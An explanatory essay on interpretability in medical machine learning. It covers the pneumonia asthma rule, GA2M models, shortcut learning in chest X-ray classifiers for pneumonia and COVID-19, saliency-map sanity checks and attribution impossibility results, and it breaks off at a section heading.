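The project, based in Pittsburgh, aimed to cut the cost of care by finding pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models for this task. It used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia in the late 1980s, about 11 per cent of whom died. Each record covered 46 variables, including age, asthma, blood pressure, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. The researchers built the models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

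One model was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors. Another was a list of if-then rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict death". The neural network had about 600 weights, and the paper already reported that it is difficult to inspect such a network to see what it has learned.

A false "low risk" prediction could send home a patient who then dies, which is much more serious than the expense of a hospital bed wasted on a false "high risk". *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) put the cost of a hospital case in 1994 at $7,517, against at most $421 for a patient at home. The 1997 comparison therefore judged the models by how many patients died among those each model predicted would survive, rather than by overall accuracy. Among the roughly 30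 per cent of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5 per cent died.

Another paper from the project built the error costs into the rules themselves. In 1995 Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, told their software how many times worse a false "low risk" was than a false "high risk", and had it choose a new set of rules for each ratio. These are some of the results on the 4,352 test patients:

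| A false "low risk" counts as | Patients rated low risk | Deaths among them | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times as bad | 98.9% | 422 | 89.9% |
| 10 times as bad | 67.2% | 88 | 73.6% |
| 30 times as bad | 34.9% | 15 | 44.6% |

The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1 per cent among patients rated low risk, which the rules first achieved at a ratio of 30 to 1. That set of rules misclassified more than half of all patients, but 2,395 of its 2,410 errors were survivors rated high risk. By the threshold formula, that ratio means admitting anyone whose risk of death is above 1/31, or about 3.2 per cent.

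### The asthma rule

The researchers had thus been careful about error costs, but there was a problem with what the models had learned. Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounted that the rule-learning software had produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project. The 1997 paper lists asthma among its variables but does not mention the rule.

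The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average. A doctor who relied on the rule would have sent home patients whose survival depended on being in hospital.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks had this fault but did not observe it. They reasoned that if the rules had picked up the pattern, then "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". The inference is reasonable because both kinds of model learned from the same records. But Sullivan (2022) points out in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* that, to her knowledge, nobody applied explanation techniques to the network itself.

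The usual tools might well have worked here. Asthma was a single, clearly labelled input, so a researcher could have switched it from "no" to "yes" for a few hundred patients and watched the scores. But the records also included a count of each patient's chronic diseases, including asthma, so changing asthma alone would have produced records that no real patient could have. A feature attribution for a patient with asthma would probably also have shown that asthma lowered the score. A doctor would still have had to notice that the effect was in the wrong direction.

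The researchers also knew several ways to repair the asthma fault in a network, such as removing the asthma variable or retraining the network without asthma patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also got more aggressive care, and a network had learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers could easily test a variable they suspected, but the rule about asthma had surprised them. The project went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

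They may not have given up much accuracy. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. In the 2005 study, which used a second, smaller set of patients, the best neural network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But a set of readable rules scored 0.851, close enough to the network that the difference could be due to chance. Logistic regression's low score may also be partly due to chance, because the same method had scored 0.828 when trained on fewer patients.

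Readability is also a matter of degree. The rule sets in the 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 rules each, so someone had to go through a long list to find the one about asthma.

### Why a test on more patients would not have helped

The project relied on the assumption that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital is also very unlikely to die at home. This assumption is easy to overlook, but Ambrosino and colleagues listed it among the limitations of their study, and the 1997 paper sets it out in its discussion. The asthma rule revealed patients for whom the assumption was false, which stating it had not done.

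The models estimated

P(death | the patient's findings, usual hospital care),

while a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs

P(death | the patient's findings, care at home).

For most patients with mild pneumonia, the risk of dying with the usual care may be close to the risk of dying at home. But suppose, to use invented numbers, that 2 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 15 per cent would die at home. A model that has learned the data perfectly gives asthma patients a risk of 2 per cent. That is below the threshold of 3.2 per cent, so the model recommends sending them home.

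The model passes when it is tested on new patients from the same hospitals. Those hospitals put their asthma patients in intensive care too, so 2 per cent of them die, as the model predicts. If somebody corrects the prediction to 15 per cent, the model scores worse on the same test than the dangerous original, because far fewer than 15 per cent of the asthma patients in the test die.

Adding data from more hospitals would not have solved the problem either. The records already came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, and the pattern appeared in them because hospitals commonly sent asthma patients to intensive care. External validation would have exposed the fault only if it had included evidence about similar patients at home.

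The best evidence would come from an experiment that assigned patients to hospital or home at random, but Cooper and colleagues dismissed this as unethical because some very ill people would end up at home. The 2005 paper used the next best source, a study that followed both kinds of patient, with 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax. Of the 686 patients in the test set, doctors had treated 280 at home, and five of these (1.8 per cent) died or became dangerously ill. The neural network would have recommended home treatment for 394, of whom five (1.3 per cent) had such an outcome, so it looked slightly safer than the doctors while admitting far fewer people. Cooper and colleagues estimated that using the network across American emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year.

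But at least 114 of the 394 had been in hospital, because doctors had sent only 280 patients home. The study had to assume that those 114 or more patients would have done just as well at home. The authors said so, and argued that the assumption is more believable when a model recommends home treatment only for patients at very low risk. That argument does not help with asthma, because the models would have rated asthma patients as very low risk. Home-treated patients also provide little evidence about a condition if doctors keep nearly everyone who has it in hospital. Such a study has the least evidence about cases where the model disagrees with the doctors, which are the only cases in which the model would change anything.

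Sullivan treats the episode as an example of link uncertainty. That seems right, because the models described their data well but the data were about the wrong situation. Still, the researchers found the specific problem by reading a rule. The general worry about hospital data would have applied equally to all 46 variables, so it would not have shown which one was at fault.

### A model with terms that people can read and correct

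Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients in 2015 with a newer kind of model, which they hoped would be as accurate as the opaque ones and still readable. It is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. Its formula is

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so its expected value, E[*y*], is the probability of death, *p*. The function g converts *p* to log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so that whatever the terms on the other side add up to, the result corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. The constant β₀ is the baseline. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing the contribution of one variable, such as age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ adds the extra contribution of a pair of variables, such as age and cancer.

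Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. A GA2M can learn curves of any shape, and people can still look at each one separately. Each pair of variables becomes a heat map, a grid coloured by risk. The 46 variables form 1,035 possible pairs, and the software kept the 10 most useful. The model therefore has 56 terms, which a doctor could look through in an afternoon.

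A term raises a patient's predicted risk where its curve is above zero and lowers it where the curve is below zero. The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 up to the age of 50, passes zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The software shifts every curve so that it averages zero across the training patients, which lets people delete a term without distorting the average prediction.

The asthma term was below zero, so the new model had learned the old mistake. Suppose that a patient's other terms and the baseline add up to −3.3, and that the asthma term is −0.4 (again an invented figure). There are then three options:

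| Asthma term | Total log odds | Predicted risk of death | Decision at a 3.2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As learned, −0.4 | −3.7 | 2.4% | Send home |
| Deleted, 0 | −3.3 | 3.6% | Admit |
| Redrawn by a doctor, +0.4 | −2.9 | 5.2% | Admit |

The doctor cannot determine from the data whether +0.4 is correct, because the data include no comparable patients at home. To choose the number, the doctor has to judge how much worse asthma makes untreated pneumonia and how bad it would be to guess too low. A readable model therefore still involves inductive risk, but the person who takes the risk can at least see where it is.

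Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. The researchers on the original project had not recognised either problem, which supports their fear that the neural networks might contain further faults. But they also had readable models of the same patients, which suggests that being able to read a model does not guarantee that its users will find such problems.

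The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and when the researchers looked into it, they found no patients with a recorded heart rate in that range. The database had entered a zero for the 91 per cent of patients whose heart rate was normal or missing.

The table below gives the AUC scores. The second column is for a much larger task, predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days.

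| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many small decision trees and are hard to read. The GA2M did slightly better than both on pneumonia. The comparison does not include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues write that the old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would put it at roughly 0.86, about level with the GA2M.

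The second task also shows that a readable model can become too large for anyone to check term by term. That model had more than 4,000 terms, so the researchers sorted them by how much each contributed to a particular patient's score and showed the top six. This resembles a feature attribution, except that it is perfectly faithful, because the listed contributions are the numbers the model adds up. But a harmful term that rarely makes the top six could go unnoticed for a long time.

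### Interpretable models or proven reliability

The pneumonia researchers chose readable models over the most accurate ones. Whether others should do the same is disputed. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they should use models that are interpretable from the start. She thinks that explaining an opaque model afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm.

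The pneumonia case supports Rudin about as strongly as a single case can. Readable models exposed a potentially fatal error, people could correct it, and by 2015 models could be readable without losing accuracy. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) adds that empirical studies have found no clear general trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But the case is unusually favourable to Rudin because each of the 46 variables meant something to a doctor. The skin-cancer classifier takes in more than 268,000 colour values per photograph, and a doctor could not say how any one of them should affect the risk of melanoma.

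The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite view in a 2019 article on accuracy and explainability in medicine. According to Buijsman, London argues that doctors have often used treatments that work without knowing why, so it is unreasonable to hold AI to a higher standard. Where nobody understands the underlying causes, insisting on an explainable but less accurate model can harm patients whose illnesses it misses. This is a serious point, because if the only readable pneumonia model had been much less accurate than the network, using it would also have led to deaths.

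The case shows that London's argument depends on which outcome the model predicts accurately. The neural network accurately predicted which patients died under hospital care. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know how many patients would die if it followed the model's advice, and no accuracy score on past records measures this.

A clinical trial could test the model without anyone looking inside it. Cooper and colleagues suggested giving the model's predictions to some doctors, chosen at random, and comparing their patients with those of the other doctors. If patients did at least as well with the model, and more of them stayed at home, that would be direct evidence in its favour. The pneumonia case does not refute this version of London's position, which relies on a trial. But the trial would expose asthma patients to the error before anyone discovered it, and might not reveal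 it at all. Suppose that 500 out of 10,000 patients in the trial have asthma, and that following the model's advice raises their death rate from 2 to 15 per cent, causing 65 deaths. If the model also prevents 100 deaths among the other patients, the trial would show 35 fewer deaths overall and the model would look successful. The researchers could find the problem by analysing asthma patients separately, but they would need a reason to choose that group.

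Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, defends a broader notion of reliability. According to computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable system, even if nobody can trace how the system reached it. A reliable system is right most of the time and has been designed, coded and maintained in line with what Durán calls reliability indicators. These include good scientific practice and the judgment of expert communities as well as technical performance.

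On this view, a highly accurate model can still be unreliable. Durán's example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Durán counts it as unreliable despite its AUC of 0.954.

An expert would be suspicious of a model that predicts criminality from faces as soon as the task is described, but predicting death from blood pressure and X-rays sounds respectable. An expert could still have objected, as the project's own members did, that the models had learned only from hospital patients, and under computational reliabilism that can count against using the models to send people home. So the case does not refute Durán. But that objection would have applied equally to every model in the project, including the ones the researchers could repair, and they could repair a model only if they knew how it used asthma.

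### What the person deciding needs

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on whether the output can be verified independently. If an algorithm classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor takes a biopsy, and Robbins sees no ethical need for an explanation once the result is in. An explanation would matter for an output that cannot be verified, such as the claim that someone is the best candidate for a job. But Robbins thinks current tools can't supply a trustworthy one, because they translate patterns that humans cannot express, and nobody can check the translation. The practical remedy is to avoid opaque models wherever people need to interpret them.

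A prediction of death is hard to verify safely. If the doctor admits the patient, nobody learns what would have happened at home, and if the doctor sends the patient home, only the patient's death may show that the prediction was wrong. In the biopsy example, doctors test the moles that the algorithm flags, so they can catch false alarms but not the more dangerous error, a melanoma that the algorithm calls harmless. The distinction would be more useful if it were based on whether someone can verify an output in time to prevent the more harmful error. Robbins's doubts about explanation tools also apply less to the pneumonia network, because anyone could have changed the asthma input to check the claim that asthma lowers the score.

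In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) propose replacing explainability with justifiability. They distinguish motivating reasons, which led to a decision, from normative reasons, which count in favour of it. An explanation has to give motivating reasons, and they think the usual tools cannot do this for an opaque model. A justification needs only normative reasons, so they conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

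This gives the right verdict on the asthma rule, since the fact that patients do well in intensive care is no reason to keep them out of it. But a bad score can still have a plausible justification. The network might rate a 35-year-old with asthma, normal blood pressure and a clear mind as low risk. Youth and normal blood pressure are real reasons to send a patient home, and a doctor might be satisfied with them. If asthma had pulled the score below the threshold, however, the doctor would need to know the motivating reason to catch the error. A justification of the model as a whole would therefore have to cover how it treats asthma, which someone would first have to find out.

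Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but points out that an accurate AI system can still fail to improve the decisions of the people using it. In one experiment he cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent with help from a system that was 86 per cent accurate, mostly because they stuck to their own answers when it disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters did worse with an 85 per cent accurate system than with a 75 per cent accurate one, because they put in less effort. Standard feature attributions and counterfactual explanations have done little to help. Explanations designed to make a particular answer easier to check have done better in a few studies.

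Doctors' common sense would have been an uncertain safeguard against the pneumonia network's error. Most doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and many would have overruled a low-risk rating for a patient with asthma. But after months of accurate predictions, some might have stopped checking the ratings closely.

Buijsman recommends giving opaque models roles in which a person can explain the final decision without referring to the model. In one of his examples, a health insurer's system pays claims that score well and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. A hospital could have used the pneumonia network in a similar way, admitting everyone it rated as high risk and leaving the other patients to doctors who did not see the score. The patients with asthma would then have been safe even though nobody knew what the network had learned about them.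 But the hospital would have lost most of the savings, which were supposed to come from sending home patients whom doctors would have admitted.

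## Chest X-ray classifiers that relied on irrelevant features

Every variable in the pneumonia project had a name, so a researcher who suspected a problem with the asthma variable could switch it on and watch the score change. This is much harder with X-rays, because a network that reads them typically starts from the grey values of about 50,000 pixels, none of which means anything by itself. Such networks are prone to shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but have little to do with the disease, such as a marker in the corner of the film.

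### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new patients from both institutions and on patients from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The study used 158,323 X-rays in total. About 34 per cent of those from Mount Sinai had a pneumonia label, compared with only about 1 per cent of those from the NIH and Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, and the software that labelled its X-rays also counted cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

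The table gives the AUC scores.

| Training data | New patients from the same source | Patients in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources looks far better than the other two only when tested on a mix of the two groups of patients, where it scored 0.931. It scored 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone, about the same as the networks trained on a single source.

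Mixing X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH rewards a network for recognising the hospital. The AUC is based on random pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. In about 73 per cent of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so a program given only the hospital gets them all right. In another 25 per cent, both patients are from the same hospital, so the program has to guess and gets half of them right. Its AUC should therefore be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a program, which used no X-rays, and it scored 0.861.

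Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. This shows that the X-rays contained information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test that, they assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, each set with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1 per cent of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana. The network had learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia, and seems to have learned less about pneumonia itself as a result.

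In a screening test, missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than a false alarm, so the researchers set the threshold in each test to catch about 95 per cent of cases. The network trained on both sources then gave false alarms for 29 per cent of people without pneumonia in the mixed test set, compared with 55 per cent at Mount Sinai and 77 per cent at both the NIH and Indiana. The mixed test therefore greatly understated the false alarm rate at every hospital. A shared threshold could also hide missed cases at the NIH, because about 92 per cent of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test set were from Mount Sinai. A threshold that caught 95 per cent of all cases could still miss more than half of those at the NIH.

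The network trained on both sources still had the highest score in Indiana, although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the differences could be due to chance. The shortcut made this network look much more accurate than it was, though it may have been no worse a choice than the other two. A hospital needs to know the real error rates to weigh missed cases against false alarms.

To find out how a network could recognise the hospital, the researchers divided X-rays into a seven-by-seven grid and measured how strongly each square indicated that the image came from the NIH. The corners were especially informative, partly because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side. But on average, 36 of the 49 squares were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty. The differences between hospitals' images may come from the scanner or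 from how the hospital compresses its files, in which case they also appear in the part of the image showing the lungs. Cropping out the tokens would not have removed these differences, and a map that highlighted the lungs would have suggested that the network was detecting disease even if it was recognising the hospital.

A network trained and used at a single hospital could have the same problem. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1 against 32.8 per cent). The researchers learned that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency X-rays were stored with black and white reversed. They noticed this only after going through the images by hand.

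### COVID-19 classifiers that used markers and positioning

In 2020 many researchers reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, which would have been useful where laboratory tests were scarce. A false negative could put an infectious patient on an ordinary ward, and a false positive could put an uninfected patient among people with COVID-19. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt similar networks to find out what they had learned.

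Their first data set took its positive and negative cases from different places, which is common practice. It combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 NIH X-rays of people without COVID-19. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that this lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets" without learning anything about the disease. The second data set seemed safer because its positive and negative cases both came from the Valencia region of Spain, though from different periods and partly from different hospitals.

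The networks did almost perfectly on new X-rays from their own data set but much worse on X-rays from the other. DeGrave and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for networks trained on one data set and from 0.995 to 0.70 for those trained on the other. Simpler models showed a similar drop. The networks also did worse on the other data set when the positive test cases were limited to those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so the drop was not just due to infected patients with normal-looking lungs.

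DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted the markers for left and right, arrows drawn on the published figures, the image edges and the diaphragm.

They also trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network alters images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. It learned to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa, so its changes show how the two groups differ. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of disease, but it also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers' predictions reliably changed for the altered images, so at least some of these differences affected the predictions.

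Neither method shows how much a particular marker matters, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimate for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to almost 50 per cent. For the positive patient it fell only from 99.995 to 98.8 per cent. In another negative X-ray, the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in the positive images, and the estimate rose from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. As a control, they made 1,000 similar changes with random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect.

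These experiments measure input sensitivity directly and show why its size matters. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the classifier would have diagnosed a healthy patient with COVID-19 after the marker was swapped, but not after the shoulders were moved.

External validation, which tests a network on independent data from elsewhere, revealed a problem, but it can miss shortcuts that work everywhere. The positive and negative patients were positioned differently in both data sets, so a network that used positioning would have kept some of its accuracy in the external test. Networks can also tell a patient's sex from an X-ray at new hospitals, which would help them predict COVID-19 if more men than women had it. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. About half of the performance disappeared in the external test, and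 some of the rest was probably due to positioning.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone relies on a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check for one possible shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. It reports that these networks could tell positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents software that checks large collections and flags images for people to review. Both approaches work best for problems that people have already anticipated.

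### Whether a saliency map depends on the model

The saliency maps in the COVID-19 study were useful because the researchers tested what the maps suggested. Without such tests, a map can look convincing but reveal almost nothing about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this by replacing a network's learned weights with random values and checking whether its maps changed.

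The test replaced each network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so a map that describes what the network has learned should change completely. The networks tested included Inception v3, which the skin-cancer classifier was also based on.

Simple gradient maps, which measure the effect of small changes to each pixel, did change. So did maps from Grad-CAM, a method that works from the network's last image-processing layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, which ignores negative influences as it works back through the network, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training. Such a map of a chest X-ray could trace the ribs and lungs neatly regardless of how the network reached its diagnosis.

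Integrated gradients, another popular method, had a less obvious problem. It adds up the gradients as the image gradually changes from a blank baseline into the real picture. After the researchers randomised several layers, a bird was still recognisable in the map, but the pattern of positive and negative contributions was no longer related to that in the original map. Someone looking at the map could easily have thought it was still valid.

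In a second test, Adebayo, Gilmer and their co-authors trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. These networks had learned no real connection between pictures and labels, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. If a map stays the same when a network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task. If a picture contains only one object, a map will probably highlight that object whatever the network has learned. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps clearly differed from those for a random network. This is a good reason not to reject the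 method on the randomisation test alone. But the objects in these pictures were separate and easy to see, whereas traces of a scanner can be spread over the whole X-ray.

### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues knew that their data were likely to contain shortcuts, but a hospital that buys a classifier may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation tools in this situation by adding shortcuts to the training data. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate the stage of bone growth), X-rays of knees (to detect arthritis) and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class, such as children before puberty.

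They then checked that each network used the shortcut by adding it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut only if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the class with the shortcut. For comparison, they trained normal networks in which fewer than 10 per cent switched.

When the researchers knew about the tag and included it in the test image, the attribution maps usually highlighted it, but the maps were much less successful with the blurred background. They also often highlighted the tag when the network did not use it. The researchers scored how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On the hand X-rays, simple gradient maps scored 0.65 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the normal one. On the dog photographs, the maps for the normal network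 scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.71.

The explanation tool therefore has its own false positives and false negatives, which have different consequences. A hospital may reject a good classifier because of a false alarm, or use a dangerous one because the tool missed a real shortcut.

To imitate a user who doesn't know about the shortcut, the researchers compared the two networks' maps on images without it. They concluded that the maps could not reliably reveal the problem. Their numbers are less clear, because three of the four attribution methods gave similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42, which the researchers classify as weak, so the maps did differ. But a user normally has no clean network to compare with, and a map of an untagged X-ray cannot highlight the tag.

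*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations of networks with and without a shortcut, using a measure that works for all types of explanation. The comparison is evidence that the explanations contain useful information, but it does not show whether people can use it.

Adebayo, Muelly and their co-authors tested that with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only its predictions. Others also saw saliency maps, the training images that had influenced a prediction most, or scores from TCAV, a tool that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user has chosen. These were the median ratings for the network with a shortcut:

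| What participants saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but the typical participant rejected the network only when warned and given a tool that tested for the shortcut by name. Most participants were probably not dog experts, so radiologists might do better with X-rays. They would recognise a hospital tag as irrelevant, for example, but might not notice a slight blur or the effects of file compression.

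### When attribution is no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on how far better methods could fix this problem within a large family that includes integrated gradients and SHAP. SHAP scores features by comparing the model's output with its average output on other data.

These methods have two properties. They are complete, which means that the attributions φ₁, φ₂, and so on add up to the difference between the output for this patient and the average output for a set of baseline cases:

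Σ φⱼ = f(*x*) − E[f(*X*)].

They are also linear, so if a model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

Suppose that someone wants to use the attribution to decide whether a model is sensitive to small changes in a feature. Call the worst-case probability of recognising a sensitive model the detection rate, and the worst-case probability of recognising an insensitive one the clearance rate. The theorem states that

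detection rate + clearance rate ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat it.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value, and some of the baseline cases lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. Second, the model could be any of a wide variety of functions, including ones made of straight segments with different slopes. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but a model known to be linear does not, and attributions work well for it.

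An invented example shows how the methods can fail. Suppose a marker in the corner of an X-ray has a brightness of 0.5, and the baseline is a black corner with a brightness of 0. Three models all give the patient a score of 0.12, and only the marker changes.

| Model | Score at 0 (baseline) | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 (patient) | Score at 0.6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
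| B | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | +0.10 |

Since only one feature varies, completeness requires its attribution to equal the patient's score minus the baseline score. That attribution is 0 for both models A and B. But A's score does not depend on the marker, while B's would drop below a threshold of 0.1 if the marker were slightly brighter, and the patient would be sent home. For model C, the attribution is positive even though small changes in the marker's brightness do not affect the score.

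A defender of attribution could reply that the value for model C is correct, because the marker did raise the score by 0.10 compared with a black corner. Anyone who wants to know what would happen without the marker has the right answer. I think this is a fair point about what the numbers mean, but users then have to know what the method measures.

The theorem is also about the worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, while a shortcut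 like a hospital tag covers many pixels.

Their alternative is to change the input many times and record the model's output. Suppose a user wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in one feature can move the output by more than 1 percentage point, and that the output can't change faster than the feature does. If the model is that sensitive, each random try has at least a 40 per cent chance of showing it. Five tries raise the chance to at least 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent, and never give a false alarm. For ten pixels that vary together, a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 tries, and the number grows exponentially with more pixels. Random search is therefore infeasible for a whole X-ray, but testing one suspected feature, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, takes only a few tries.

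### Whether explanations help doctors

Doctors might still make better decisions with an imperfect explanation than with none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it reviews, about 16 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a saliency map. The increase from adding the saliency map was small enough to be due to chance.

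In another of the eight studies, 118 people compared three types of explanation. Counterfactual explanations did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and more trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. An explanation that made people trust the COVID-19 classifiers would have done harm.

Researchers have to show doctors bad explanations to find out whether they notice them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test for software that recommends insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the reasons for each recommendation, had experts check that the results were not plausible by accident, and then showed the shuffled explanations to doctors without saying that anything was wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a simulation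 in which intensive-care doctors received both safe and unsafe recommendations with explanations. Unlike a satisfaction survey, both designs can show whether doctors accept an explanation because it is correct or just because it is there.

### What a check must include when errors are costly

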